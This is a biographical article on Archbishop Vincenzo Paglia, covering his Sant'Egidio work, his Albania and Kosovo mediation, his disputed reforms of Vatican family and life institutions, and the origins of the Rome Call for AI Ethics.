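# Vincenzo Paglia's career, from the Community of Sant'Egidio to the Pontifical Academy for Life

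## Who is Vincenzo Paglia, and what did he do before he worked in the Vatican?

Vincenzo Paglia (born 21 April 1945) is an Italian Catholic archbishop. He spent thirty years as a priest in Rome, most of them in one parish, and during the 1990s he mediated in Albania and Kosovo for the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay association. He then led a diocese in central Italy for twelve years. From 2012 to 2025 he headed three Vatican institutions concerned with family and life, and in 2020 he signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles for artificial intelligence.

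The main dates in Vincenzo Paglia's career appear in the biography on his own website and in Catholic-Hierarchy's *Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia*, part of an independent database of bishops. The two sources differ by one day on his date of birth, which the database lists as 20 April.

| Years | Office |
|---|---|
| 1970–1973 | Curate at Casal Palocco, Rome |
| 1981–2000 | Parish priest of Santa Maria in Trastevere, Rome |
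| 2000–2012 | Bishop of Terni-Narni-Amelia |
| 2002–2014 | President of the Catholic Biblical Federation |
| 2004–2009 | Chairman of the Italian bishops' commission for ecumenism and dialogue |
| 2009–2012 | President of the Umbrian bishops' conference |
| 2012–2016 | President of the Pontifical Council for the Family |
| 2016–2025 | President of the Pontifical Academy for Life |
| 2016–2025 | Grand Chancellor of the John Paul II Institute |

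The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church under the pope, and its offices make up the Roman Curia. The Pontifical Council for the Family was the Curia office for family matters until 2016, when the new Dicastery for the Laity, Family and Life absorbed it. The Pontifical Academy for Life ("the Academy"), which John Paul II founded in 1994, advises the Vatican on the ethics of human life. Its members come from science, medicine, law and theology. The John Paul II Institute is a pontifical institute in Rome for the study of marriage and family. Its Grand Chancellor oversees it on the pope's behalf and ranks above its academic head.

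### Training, Trastevere and Sant'Egidio

Paglia comes from Boville Ernica, a town in the province of Frosinone, south-east of Rome. He attended the Pontifical Roman Minor and Major Seminaries and took degrees in philosophy and theology at the Pontifical Lateran University and in pedagogy at the University of Urbino. He became a priest of the diocese of Rome on 15 March 1970. His first post was as a curate in Casal Palocco, on the western outskirts of the city. He later became rector of the church of Sant'Egidio in Rome's Trastevere quarter, and in 1981 parish priest of the neighbouring basilica, Santa Maria in Trastevere. In 1982 he started a Christmas lunch there for homeless and poor people.

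The lunch was a project of the Community of Sant'Egidio, which began in Rome in 1968. Its early work included schools for children from the Roman slums and help for isolated old people, immigrants, prisoners and drug addicts, according to *ZUPPI Card. Matteo Maria*, the Holy See Press Office's biography of one of the community's best-known priests. The community also organises meetings between religions. It is independent of the Vatican, although the Church approved its statute in 1986, according to a press article in the community's archive. Its aims under the statute are evangelisation, aid to the poor and interreligious dialogue.

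Paglia was the community's ecclesiastical assistant, the priest who looks after the members' spiritual life in a Catholic lay association, while lay people normally run it. He held the post until he became a bishop in 2000. Matteo Zuppi, now a cardinal, had been his assistant priest in Trastevere since 1981 and then succeeded him in both the parish and the community.

Paglia joined the Community of Sant'Egidio early and became its leading priest, but he probably did not found it. Some biographical accounts call him a co-founder in 1968, when he was a 23-year-old student, but they offer no evidence. A start in the early 1970s is much better supported. The community's *Paglia Vincenzo*, a short biography for its peace meetings, dates his involvement from then and calls him its spiritual counsellor. The Holy See Press Office names the historian Andrea Riccardi as the founder, as Paglia himself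 did in a 1999 article. Paglia does not claim on his own website to have founded the community.

### Albania, 1991 to 1993

Albania's communist government declared the country the world's first atheist state in 1967. It closed the churches, imprisoned or killed many of the clergy and cut off contact with Rome. After the ban on worship ended in late 1990, the Holy See had to find out what was left of the Albanian church and what the government would give back.

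Paglia told Rome Reports, a television agency that covers the Vatican, that he was the first Catholic priest allowed into Albania, on 13 March 1991. His website also places his entry before that month's free elections. A history of Albania on the website of the US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB) confirms that a Vatican delegation entered in March 1991, without naming its members. The date is therefore fairly secure, but Paglia is the only source for the claim that he was first. That claim can only refer to foreign priests, because Albania still had its own clergy who had survived prison.

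Vincenzo Paglia writes that, as a member of the papal delegation, he obtained the reopening of the seminary and the return of the cathedral in Shkodër, the centre of Albanian Catholicism in the north. The seminary had belonged to the Jesuits until the authorities shut it in 1946, and it reopened in October 1991, according to WordDisk's *Albanian Pontifical Seminary*. The state had used the cathedral as a gymnasium for decades, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that it was reconsecrated on Christmas Eve 1992. Four months later, John Paul II ordained four bishops there.

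The Vatican and Albania established diplomatic relations before the seminary or the cathedral reopened. John Paul II created a papal embassy in Tirana with the letter *Commodioribus iam* of 7 September 1991. According to the USCCB history, the Albanian prime minister took the initiative by asking for relations. Paglia's visits in the spring had given the two governments a working contact, which probably helped, but the formal decision was up to the two states.

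### The Kosovo education agreement

Paglia's best-documented mediation concerned schools in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia with a large ethnic Albanian majority. Stefan Troebst, who then directed the European Centre for Minority Issues, used the documents to reconstruct it in a chapter of *The Kosovo Crisis* (1999), a collection of Oxford workshop papers by Barutciski, Roberts and colleagues.

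In 1989 Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, removed what remained of Kosovo's autonomy, and the authorities closed the Albanian university in Pristina and all Albanian secondary schools. Kosovo Albanians responded with a parallel school system in private premises, short of money and teaching material. By 1996 the system had more than 27,000 primary pupils, 60,000 secondary pupils and 20,000 university students. Their political leader, Ibrahim Rugova, kept to non-violent resistance. Diplomats tried and failed to settle the schools question in 1992 and 1993. The Dayton peace accord of 1995, which ended the war in Bosnia, left Kosovo out.

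Sant'Egidio took up the same subject in 1996. According to its own account, *THE "METHOD" OF SANT'EGIDIO*, it chose the subject because a humanitarian deal could bring Albanians a tangible gain and lower the tension without touching the status of the province. Contacts with the Serbian church opened a channel to Belgrade. Secret talks followed in Rome, and the Yugoslav ambassador took part. Troebst names Paglia as the broker, but wrongly calls him the community's chairman. The negotiators drafted the text in Italian and had it translated into Serbian and Albanian. Milošević signed it in Belgrade and Rugova in Pristina on 1 September 1996.

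The public text, Rugova and Milošević's *St. Egidio Agreement on Education* (1996), has seven short paragraphs. It provides for Albanian students and teachers to return to the schools, places the matter "beyond political debate" and sets up a joint group of three members from each side to carry it out. The parties also drew up a more detailed memorandum of thirteen paragraphs, which they did not publish. Troebst reports that it restored the use of school and university premises without conditions, in proportion to the number of pupils and students. Its annex listed 24 primary schools, 66 secondary schools, seven post-secondary schools and 13 faculties of the University of Pristina.

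The news surprised both Albanians and Serbs. *KOSOVO* (1996), an AIM Press report from Pristina five days after the signing, quoted the Albanian human rights campaigner Adem Demaçi, who saw the deal as a major victory for Milošević because it reduced Kosovo to a question of local autonomy. Momčilo Trajković, a leader of the Kosovo Serbs, complained that Milošević had acted behind the Serbs' backs. Local analysts still thought it important that the two leaders had recognised each other as legitimate negotiating partners for the first time since 1989.

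The two sides then disagreed about what they had signed. The Italian draft used *studenti*, which can mean school pupils. The Serbian version had "pupils" and the Albanian one "pupils and students", so Belgrade could argue that the agreement excluded the university. The unpublished annex contradicts that reading. Belgrade also understood the return to school as a return to the state system, whereas the Albanians expected to receive the buildings and continue their own teaching in them. The text did not cover curricula, diplomas or funding. It also set no date for the Albanians' return, as Times Higher Education's *Albanians rejoin Serb fold* (1996) pointed out within weeks. The school year had already begun, and *School Can Start* (Nincic, 1996) found that no Albanian pupils or students had yet entered the buildings they had left six years before.

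Belgrade took no steps to carry out the agreement, and in the summer of 1997 Paglia tried again with two advisers, Roberto Morozzo della Rocca and Paolo Rago. The joint group met in Pristina on 9 October and in Belgrade the next day, where the talks collapsed. It met again in February 1998, and on 23 March both delegations signed a list of measures for a gradual return. Paglia signed for Sant'Egidio. Three engineering and architecture faculties were to open to Albanian students by 30 May. On 24 March the chairman of the OSCE, the pan-European security organisation, commended Paglia by name and called the decision an important but small first step.

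By then fighting had overtaken it. Earlier that month Serbian special police had attacked Albanian guerrillas in the Drenica region, and the killings there set off armed resistance. The Albanians did receive a few university buildings, but these were in such bad condition that observers compared them to empty shells.

Sources disagree about how much the agreement achieved. The Community of Sant'Egidio calls it a success and writes that Albanians got back "13 universities" and many schools before the war of 1999. Troebst concludes that the attempt to defuse the conflict through education had definitely failed. His account is more reliable because he worked from the documents and had no stake in the result. The community's figure of 13 matches the list of faculties in the annex, which suggests that it counted promised buildings as returned.

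Ivor Roberts, British ambassador in Belgrade from 1994 to 1997, wrote in his introduction to the volume by Barutciski and colleagues that the failure to carry out the agreement was one of three developments that undermined Rugova's peaceful policy and helped the Kosovo Liberation Army, the Albanian guerrilla force. He thought it trivial in itself but important in combination with the other two, the omission of Kosovo at Dayton and international recognition of Yugoslavia's borders. A German diplomat, Martin Lutz, wondered in 1997 whether health care or the media would have been a better place to start. Troebst thought nobody could know, but he defended the focus on schools because at least half of Kosovo's Albanians were under 25, and years without proper education had helped drive young people into the guerrilla force.

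Paglia's relationship with Rugova outlasted the agreement. When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, the authorities confined Rugova to his house in Pristina. Paglia recalls his efforts to free him in an article reprinted in the Community of Sant'Egidio's *Il clima di Kukes*. He travelled to Belgrade, reached Rugova by telephone on 6 April and argued to Serbian officials, including Milan Milutinović, by then Serbia's president, that Rugova could help end the war only if he were free to speak in the West. On 5 May Rugova and his family flew to Rome on an Italian military aircraft. Paglia's account does not show how far his arguments, rather than Belgrade's own calculations, led to the release.

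### Terni and the cause of Óscar Romero

John Paul II named Paglia bishop of Terni-Narni-Amelia on 4 March 2000, and he took possession of the diocese on 16 April. Terni is an industrial city in Umbria, and Paglia later described the area as among the most de-Christianised in Italy. His main aim was to restore the Church's place in the city's public life. He liked to illustrate the problem with the city's one-way streets, which made the cathedral impossible to reach by car when he arrived but not when he left. He also founded a film festival in Terni on peoples and religions.

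Much of his work in these years was outside the diocese. From 2002 he was president of the Catholic Biblical Federation, an international network that promotes Bible reading. As chairman of the Italian bishops' commission for ecumenism and dialogue, he dealt with other churches and religions, and he opposed a cooling of relations with Jewish leaders. According to his website, he also had a role in the Vatican's dialogue with the Russian and Romanian Orthodox churches. As president of the Umbrian bishops' conference from 2009, he promoted a solidarity fund for families hit by the economic crisis.

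Italian authorities later investigated the sale of a castle in Narni to a group of investors led by a financial officer of the diocese. They found that Paglia had not been involved.

While holding these offices, Paglia was also the postulator for Óscar Romero, the archbishop of San Salvador whom a gunman shot dead at the altar in March 1980. A postulator gathers the evidence for a candidate's sainthood and presents it to the Vatican. Romero had denounced killings by the Salvadoran army, and the difficult question in his case was whether he had died for his faith or for his politics. If he had died for his faith, he was a martyr, and the Church could beatify him without a miracle. Pope Francis recognised Romero as a martyr in February 2015. Romero was beatified in San Salvador that May, and Francis declared him a saint on 14 October 2018.

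## What did he change at the Vatican's family and life institutions, and why was it disputed?

Benedict XVI brought Paglia from Terni to the Roman Curia on 26 June 2012 as an archbishop and president of the Pontifical Council for the Family. Paglia ran the Council for four years with little controversy. Pope Francis then put him in charge of the John Paul II Institute and the Academy. John Paul II had founded both, and many of their teachers and members shared his approach to moral questions. Paglia changed them so thoroughly that he and his critics were still arguing about the changes in 2026, a year after he left office.

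### The Pontifical Council for the Family, 2012 to 2016

The Council promoted Catholic teaching on marriage and helped dioceses to support families. Every three years it organised the World Meeting of Families, including the 2015 meeting in Philadelphia. Paglia wanted to keep the subject out of party politics. In an early 2013 interview with the National Catholic Reporter, a broadly liberal US newspaper, he argued that the left needed the family too (*Vatican family czar says pro-life, peace-and-justice work a package deal*). He thought the main threat was individualism: "Today the 'I' is destroying the 'We.'"

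His one awkward moment at the Council came in February 2013, when he said that same-sex couples should be safe from unjust discrimination in countries where homosexual acts are illegal. Religion News Service reported on 4 February that the Vatican was signalling options for protecting gay couples, and three days later that the Vatican had backtracked. Paglia said he had only restated official teaching and had not suggested changing it. The Catechism, the Church's summary of its doctrine, gives his account some support, because it rejects unjust discrimination against homosexual people while condemning homosexual acts. The remarks probably made news because a Vatican official had spoken about couples.

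Paglia's job ended on 1 September 2016, when the new dicastery took over the Council's work. Francis had already named him president of the Academy and Grand Chancellor of the Institute on 15 August. The Tablet, a British Catholic weekly, described the appointments as strengthening Paglia's position.

### The refounding of the John Paul II Institute

John Paul II set up the Institute in 1981, after a synod of bishops on the family. Its teachers defended *Humanae Vitae*, the 1968 encyclical in which Paul VI upheld the ban on artificial contraception. They also developed John Paul II's "theology of the body", which treats sexual love as a gift of the whole person. The Institute grew to twelve sections on five continents.

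In April 2016 Francis published *Amoris Laetitia*, his conclusions from two further synods on the family. He asked priests to consider each couple's circumstances, and many bishops understood him to allow Communion for some Catholics who had divorced and remarried. Several of the Institute's professors disagreed with that reading. In his letter appointing Paglia, Francis described *Amoris Laetitia* as a development of Church teaching and asked both institutions to engage with contemporary culture and "the wounds of humanity". Francis also ended the arrangement under which the head of the Pontifical Lateran University, which houses the Institute, automatically oversaw it.

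On 8 September 2017, Francis issued the decree *Summa familiae cura*, which closed the old Institute and created the John Paul II Pontifical Theological Institute for Marriage and Family Sciences in its place. As the new name suggests, he wanted its theologians to work more closely with the social sciences.

The news worried anti-abortion Catholics, especially in the United States. Crux (2017), a US Catholic news site, interviewed Paglia and the Institute's president, Pierangelo Sequeri, and summed up their message to these readers as "Relax." Paglia said he would not allow anyone to be more pro-life than he was. Sequeri gave the theological reasons in the Vatican newspaper. His article, *Partita impegnativa posta alta*, argued that the Church had long lacked much of a theology of marriage, and that since the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s it could no longer treat married love as a private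 matter for the couple.

Teaching changed little for almost two years because the new Institute had no statutes. The statutes and a new study plan were issued in July 2019. Mastrofini (2019) reported that the changes abolished some chairs and cancelled some professors' courses. Livio Melina, the Institute's president from 2006 to 2016, lost the chair of fundamental moral theology, which studies the basis of all moral judgements. José Noriega also lost his chair.

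More departures followed within days. Cascioli (2019), in *Togliete Giovanni Paolo II dal nome dell'Istituto*, listed five:

- Stanisław Grygiel, who directed the chair named after Karol Wojtyła, the future John Paul II
- Monika Grygiel, a psychologist
- Przemysław Kwiatkowski, who taught family spirituality
- Maria Luisa Di Pietro, a bioethicist
- Vittorina Marini, who taught the theology of Mary

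Riccardo Cascioli edits *La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana*, a conservative Italian Catholic daily that campaigned against the changes. The students' representatives signed a letter of protest, and about 200 academics from several countries asked the Institute to take the teachers back. Ukrainian bishops complained to Francis that the Institute was losing its identity.

Paglia first replied publicly in September. Cascioli (2019), in *Istituto GPII, parla Paglia ma non dice nulla*, quotes him as confident that the two institutions would "overcome the perplexities" about their new structures, but complains that he explained nothing. In the National Catholic Register's *Archbishop Paglia Responds to Concerns Over John Paul II Institute's Refounding*, Paglia acknowledged the conflict and repeated the pope's aims.

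The critics objected to the procedure as well as the result. Larry Chapp, an American theologian who writes for the conservative broadcaster EWTN's National Catholic Register, argues in *Archbishop Paglia's 'Paradigm Shift' in Moral Theology Comes Into Focus* (2026) that Paglia dismissed the theologians "without proper academic due process". Fabrizio Mastrofini, who ran the press office of both institutions under Paglia, rejects this. In *Botta e risposta con l'ex portavoce di Paglia* (2026), an exchange of letters with Cascioli in La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, he describes the changes as normal turnover and accuses the professors of wanting to be untouchable. Cascioli answers that it was a purge, and that the Institute abolished Melina's subject to remove him.

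Mastrofini's description is hard to accept because the Institute did more than let contracts run out, as universities do. A new study plan removed the chair of its former president, and many of the others who left were closely linked to John Paul II. Mastrofini's own 2019 report confirms that the Institute abolished chairs and that Melina and Noriega lost theirs.

The charge about due process is less clear because it depends on a legal question. Daily Compass, the English edition of Cascioli's newspaper, pointed out that the first article of the 2017 decree abolished the old Institute. It concluded that the 2019 statutes were the first rules of a new body, not a revision of the old ones. The newspaper meant this as an accusation, but it also helps Paglia. If the old Institute no longer existed, its professors may have had no right to a chair in the new one, which could leave them out without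 bringing a case against anyone. This left them with little protection, which was the substance of their complaint.

Francis supported Paglia throughout. Five years after the refounding, the pope told the Institute's staff and students that anyone who thought its new course opposed its original mission was gravely mistaken, according to Daily Compass' *Il Papa benedice il nuovo corso del Pontificio Istituto Giovanni Paolo II*. He compared the Institute to a seed that grows and produces flowers and fruit.

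### New members for the Academy

Jérôme Lejeune, a French geneticist, had the idea for the Academy and became its first president. John Paul II wanted it to study the main problems of biomedicine and law that concern the defence of life, and to inform and train people about them. Renzo Pegoraro, then its Chancellor, recalled in the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the Presentation of the Letter of the Holy Father* (2019) that in its first two decades the Academy worked on genetics, the human embryo, reproductive technology, disability and the care of the dying.

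Francis approved a new statute for the Academy on 18 October 2016, and it took effect on 1 January 2017. It kept "the promotion and defence of human life" as the Academy's task but broadened it to include the study of respect between the sexes and the generations, the material and spiritual quality of life, and "human ecology", the balance between people and the rest of creation.

The rules for members changed more sharply. The Academy had 172 members, many appointed for life. Under the new statute, members serve five-year terms and can be reappointed until they turn 80. Paglia had all existing memberships expire at the end of 2016 so that everyone would start again on equal terms. Members no longer had to sign a promise to defend life in accordance with Church teaching, but they still had to promote and defend the value of life and human dignity as interpreted by the Magisterium, the Church's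 teaching authority. Members were also to be chosen "without any religious discrimination".

On 13 June 2017 Francis appointed 45 ordinary members of the Academy, from 27 countries. Only 13 had been members before, and most were not clergy. Some prominent opponents of abortion kept their seats, among them Cardinal Willem Eijk of Utrecht and Carl Anderson, head of the Knights of Columbus, a large American Catholic fraternity. Others were not reappointed, including Michel Schooyans and Luke Gormally, who had been among the more outspoken members. By January 2019 the Academy had 151 members: 45 ordinary members, 88 corresponding members, 14 young researchers and four honorary members.

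Paglia also looked beyond medicine and moral theology, bringing in specialists in economics, robotics and artificial intelligence, as well as non-Catholics and non-believers, according to *Mons. Paglia states that Francis wanted to update Humanae Vitae*, a report by InfoVaticana, a Spanish outlet critical of him. He wanted to extend the defence of life beyond abortion and euthanasia. The technology specialists were useful when the Academy took up AI.

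He defended the non-Catholic members as "lovers of life", even where they did not agree with the Church on every point. He argued that the Academy would have more credibility when it put the Church's case to society if people with different convictions reached the same conclusion. A parliament can dismiss a Catholic body that repeats Catholic doctrine more easily than it can dismiss a joint position of Catholics, Jews and atheists.

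The appointment of Nigel Biggar, an Anglican priest and moral theologian then at Oxford, tested this argument. He had opposed legalising assisted suicide, so on that subject he was the kind of ally Paglia wanted. But he had also once suggested that abortion might be permissible up to the eighteenth week of pregnancy. Critics asked how he could belong to a body founded to defend life from conception, and they feared that the public would take his appointment as a sign that the Church considered abortion an open question.

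The statute gave the critics a good argument, because a member who accepts some abortions can hardly defend the value of life as the Magisterium interprets it. Paglia could answer that the Academy only advises the Vatican and does not define doctrine. His claim about credibility is also hard to check, since he did not point to a law or a debate that the mixed membership had influenced.

The dispute began before Paglia became president. In 2012 the Austrian philosopher Josef Seifert, then a member of the Academy, and several others complained that it had invited speakers who did not oppose in vitro fertilisation. Schooyans warned that such dialogue was "compromising the Vatican". Paglia was able to settle the dispute in favour of one side because all the Academy's seats had become vacant at once.

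### Assisted suicide and end-of-life care

Some members used the wider freedom to discuss legislation. In early 2022 the Jesuit Carlo Casalone, a member of the Academy, argued that Catholics could accept an Italian bill on assisted suicide to prevent a referendum that might have led to euthanasia. He relied on a traditional Catholic ethical principle that allows support for an imperfect law if it limits a greater evil. Cardinal Eijk disagreed because he saw no significant moral difference between assisted suicide and euthanasia, and he expected a law on assisted suicide to lead to euthanasia.

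Paglia made a similar distinction at the journalism festival in Perugia in April 2023. He said that he personally would not practise assisted suicide, but that a legal compromise permitting it under certain conditions might be "the greatest common good concretely possible" in the circumstances. His critics considered the two positions incompatible, for the reasons Eijk had given.

In 2024 the Academy published a booklet on end-of-life care, which reaffirmed the Church's opposition to both euthanasia and assisted suicide. But it newly allowed that giving food and water to people who are dying or in a vegetative state can amount to aggressive treatment, which a patient may refuse. In the introduction, Paglia attributed the opposite view, that food and water are too basic ever to be withheld, to poorly examined clichés. Opponents such as the Italian jurist Tommaso Scandroglio saw the change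 as part of a pattern. In *Finisce l'era Paglia, la morale resta sotto le macerie*, Scandroglio (2025) called Paglia's legacy disastrous for Catholic moral teaching.

### The argument over natural law

Paglia gave his own account of these years in an interview of 21 May 2026 with Marco Bernardoni and Lorenzo Prezzi of Settimana News (2026), a site run by the Dehonians, a Catholic religious order. Most reports about the interview came from his opponents, but they quoted him at length.

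According to a hostile editorial, *Paglia e la rivoluzione permanente di Francesco* (Scandroglio, 2026), Paglia said that the Institute and the Academy had become places of "pronounced doctrinal resistance" to the pope. He said that both had been moralistic and had paid little attention to changes in society, and that their theology was a desk exercise that applied a "doctrinal algorithm" to people's lives. He also criticised the phrase "non-negotiable values", which Benedict XVI had used for principles such as the protection of life and the family.

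Paglia then explained that he had wanted to rethink the idea of nature behind natural law, which in Catholic thought is the moral order that human beings can recognise by reason from their own nature. He found the existing idea "static and immutable" and thought that all Catholic sexual ethics depended on it. *Archbishop Paglia criticizes pontifical academy, JPII Institute before his leadership*, a report by the conservative US site Catholic Culture, quotes him as saying that his opponents "had understood well: a very profound reform was at stake."

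With that sentence, Paglia accepted much of the critics' description. In 2017 he had told worried Catholics that he was as pro-life as anyone, but that addressed abortion, not the foundations of moral theology. Mastrofini still speaks of updating John Paul II's original idea. After the interview, it is hard to present the refounding as mainly adding social science to the curriculum.

The rethinking was meant to extend to contraception. Paglia said in the interview that Francis had asked him for a text for the fiftieth anniversary of *Humanae Vitae* in 2018 that would underline the encyclical's prophetic side and propose "some necessary updates". No papal document resulted, but a group of theologians wrote a base text, which the Academy published in 2022 with the papers of a three-day seminar as *Etica teologica della vita* ("Theological Ethics of Life"). Paglia wrote in the introduction of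 a "paradigm shift". In May 2023 he said that the encyclical's link between married love and procreation did not mean that every marital act had to be fruitful. This is compatible with the old teaching, which has always allowed couples to use infertile periods, but critics of the book believed that it went further and questioned the ban on contraception.

In the most detailed reply to the interview, *Le confessioni di mons. Paglia e il bivio per la morale* (June 2026), Melina first denies that the old Institute taught what Paglia attacked. John Paul II had found the traditional textbooks too legalistic and had based natural law on the dignity of the person and the experience of love. The Institute had worked with sociologists and psychologists in Bologna and Milan, met Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu scholars, and hosted moral theologians who disagreed with it. Melina's list is good evidence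 that the professors did not work in isolation, but it does not show whether what they heard ever changed their conclusions.

Melina's second argument concerns conscience. In the traditional view, a person's conscience applies a moral norm to a particular act. Melina reads the Academy's book as letting conscience create the norm, and as saying that morality requires only the good a person can achieve in their situation. No act would then be wrong in every case. He objects that the Council of Trent, in the sixteenth century, taught that God gives believers the help they need to keep his commandments, and condemned the idea that they cannot keep them. Robert Barron, a US bishop with a large online following, also argued that a coherent morality needs absolute norms and that Paglia was trying to remove them.

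The two sides agree more on other points than their language suggests. Scandroglio agrees that applying general principles to real situations requires conscience and prudence, and Paglia did not claim that circumstances can justify every act. They disagree about whether a few prohibitions, such as the one on contraception, hold without exception. Mastrofini replies that the book is a dialogue between specialists with different views and that its critics quote only the parts that suit them. He adds that some speakers at the seminar criticised the base text but refused to have their papers printed.

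Melina also thinks that Paglia closed the Institute because he found the Church's teaching on marriage unreasonable and impossible to live by. Melina gives no direct evidence for this. A simpler explanation is that Francis wanted both institutions to develop *Amoris Laetitia*, as his 2016 letter shows. Even Cascioli accepts that Paglia acted with Francis and not on his own initiative.

In *Il Papa ridia alla Chiesa il vero Istituto Giovanni Paolo II* (June 2026), Scandroglio asked Leo XIV, Francis's successor, to return the Institute to its original purpose and change its staff. Mastrofini wants historians to examine the records first, though he does not expect anyone to write a history from them for some years. He writes that Paglia had two private audiences a year with Francis and informed him of every step by letter.

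## How did artificial intelligence come onto the Academy's agenda?

In October 2017, a few months after Francis appointed the new members, the Academy held an assembly on human life in the technological era. It turned to robots in 2019 and to AI in 2020. On 28 February that year, Paglia signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, a United Nations agency and the Italian government. The people involved have since given different accounts of who started this, and critics doubt that the pledge restrains the companies that signed it.

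### Robots first, then algorithms

Francis told the 2017 assembly that the social effects of new technology urgently needed more study. He wanted the members to consider how science and technology as a whole approach the meaning and value of life, as well as to settle particular ethical or legal conflicts.

He quoted this speech in *Humana Communitas* (2019), the letter he sent Paglia for the Academy's twenty-fifth anniversary. Most of the letter concerns the weakening of human fraternity. Paragraph 10 recommends global bioethics, which ties questions of life and health to social, economic and environmental conditions worldwide. In paragraph 12, Francis asked for a study of "emergent" and "convergent" technologies. He included information technology, biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics among them, but did not use the words "artificial intelligence" anywhere in the letter. He was concerned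 that such technologies allow deep interventions in living organisms and expose the human body to market forces.

Paglia later cited the letter as the Academy's mandate for its work on AI, but it probably endorsed work already under way. At the letter's press presentation on 15 January 2019, Pegoraro listed robotics and AI among the Academy's recent studies, according to the Holy See Press Office, and the assembly on robots was only six weeks away. Academy member Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and former engineering student who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University, also spoke. He thought the greatest danger was a ruling class that made decisions about AI without understanding it, rather than AI itself.

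The assembly on "Roboethics: Humans, machines and health" met from 25 to 27 February. In his address, *Audience with the participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2019), Francis warned that the name "artificial intelligence" could mislead, because machines, however useful, remain far from human knowledge and action. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, whom Paglia was still quoting in 2023, said that present-day humanity is the last organic generation and that the next will be synthetic.

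In his own speech, *Roboethics?* (2019), Paglia feared a more immediate danger, that people would stop making decisions and simply follow the procedures a program suggested. He thanked the technology experts who had themselves asked for ethical guidance, proposed an alliance between them and the humanities, and announced AI as the theme for the following year.

Other Vatican bodies had taken up the subject earlier. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a separate institution, had held meetings on AI since 2016. Bishop Paul Tighe helped to organise the Minerva Dialogues, closed-door conversations between church officials and technology leaders. Paglia's Academy went further by inviting companies to sign a document. McCormick reported in *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) that John Kelly, an executive vice-president of IBM, knew of no earlier case.

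### The contacts with Microsoft

On 13 February 2019, twelve days before the roboethics assembly opened, Francis received Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, at his residence. They talked for half an hour about AI and unequal access to digital technology. Smith and Paglia told the pope that they would sponsor a prize for the best doctoral dissertation on AI and ethics, according to the Jesuit magazine America (2019). The winner would receive €6,000 and an invitation to Microsoft's headquarters, and would present the thesis at the Academy's assembly in February 2020. The runner-up would receive €4,000. The Academy had therefore chosen AI as its next theme before the assembly on robots met, and Microsoft already knew of the choice.

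Accounts differ on how Smith came to be there. The Washington Post's *How Pope Francis became the AI ethicist for tech titans* (2024) traces the relationship to a speech on AI ethics that Benanti gave in 2018. A senior Microsoft representative in Italy heard it, and the two began to meet regularly. They then brought in Paglia, who wanted to widen the Academy's work.

Benanti gave a fuller account in 2023 on Smith's podcast, *Tools and Weapons*, in the episode *Father Paolo Benanti*. He had spoken about algorithms and ethics in a setting connected with the Italian embassy to the Holy See, and Pier Luigi Dal Pino of Microsoft told him that his ideas were close to the company's. As his contacts grew, Benanti went to Paglia, who had been his parish priest when he was a boy. Paglia agreed that AI was "the next big thing".

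Paglia's version starts later and with a more senior person. In February 2025 he told Allaire (2025), an interviewer for Vatican News, that "the successor of Bill Gates" had approached him personally out of worry about the new technologies. Paglia evidently meant Smith, Microsoft's president, who did not succeed Gates as chief executive. He also misdated the signing of the Rome Call by a month, so his account is imprecise. He told much the same story in Fox Business' *Pope Leo*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report from 2025. Microsoft asked for a meeting in early 2019, and people in Paglia's office warned him that Smith wanted "the Vatican's stamp of approval", perhaps to help sales. Paglia met him anyway, and they got on at once.

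In an interview with Tews (2025), *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Benanti placed the first contacts between large US technology companies and the Vatican even earlier, in 2016 and 2017. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google did visit in 2016, but Benanti was speaking of the Vatican in general rather than the Academy in particular.

These accounts are mostly compatible. The companies began talking to other Vatican offices in 2016, Dal Pino met Benanti in 2018, Benanti got Paglia interested, and Microsoft then asked for a meeting between Paglia and Smith. It is unclear whether Paglia had dealt with Microsoft before early 2019. The Washington Post suggests he had, whereas Paglia treats the company's request as the beginning.

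It is also unclear who first proposed a written charter. Paglia says the idea came out of his contact with Microsoft's leadership, and Benanti says he developed it with Microsoft and others. By both accounts, the company was involved from the start. McCormick adds that Microsoft hosted representatives of the Academy and commented on the text while they were drafting it. The Academy was interested in technology before these contacts, but without them it would probably have held a conference on AI, as it had on robots, and not asked anyone to sign a pledge.

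### Paglia's reasons

On 25 February 2020, the day before the Academy's assembly on "The 'good' algorithm?" opened, Paglia explained why AI was the Academy's concern. His statement is in the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020). He began by claiming that humanity had acquired the power to destroy itself, first through nuclear weapons, then through ecological damage and now through technology, in an "explosion of intelligence". A threat to all human life fell within the Academy's mission to defend it.

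He did not explain how AI might destroy humanity. In 2023 he repeated the comparison but spoke of "new technologies" in general, including changes to the human genome. By 2025 he worried that unequal access to technology could cause conflicts worse than nuclear ones. He probably meant the comparison to show how serious the subject was, rather than to offer a worked-out theory of the risk.

Paglia argued that important choices in medicine, the economy and social life now result partly from human will and partly from calculations by algorithms, which makes it harder to understand what is being decided, foresee the effects and say who is responsible. In a hospital, treatment may depend on many small steps that nobody fully controls. This is a practical problem for an academy of medical ethics, which has to know who made a choice before it can judge it. Maria Chiara Carrozza, a professor of bioengineering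 who spoke after Paglia, concluded that AI should support doctors without reducing their responsibility.

Paglia concluded that people should humanise technology, not "technologise" humanity. He insisted that the Academy was not abandoning abortion, euthanasia or its other traditional subjects. But his argument depended on the wider meaning of "life" that had already caused disputes over the Academy's statute and members.

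### Benanti and algorethics

Benanti's main idea about technology came from his doctoral studies. A professor at Georgetown University showed him the highway from Manhattan to Long Island and told him that its planner, Robert Moses, had designed the bridges so that buses could not pass. Benanti concluded that every technology distributes power, whatever its maker intends, and that ethics should examine who gains and who loses.

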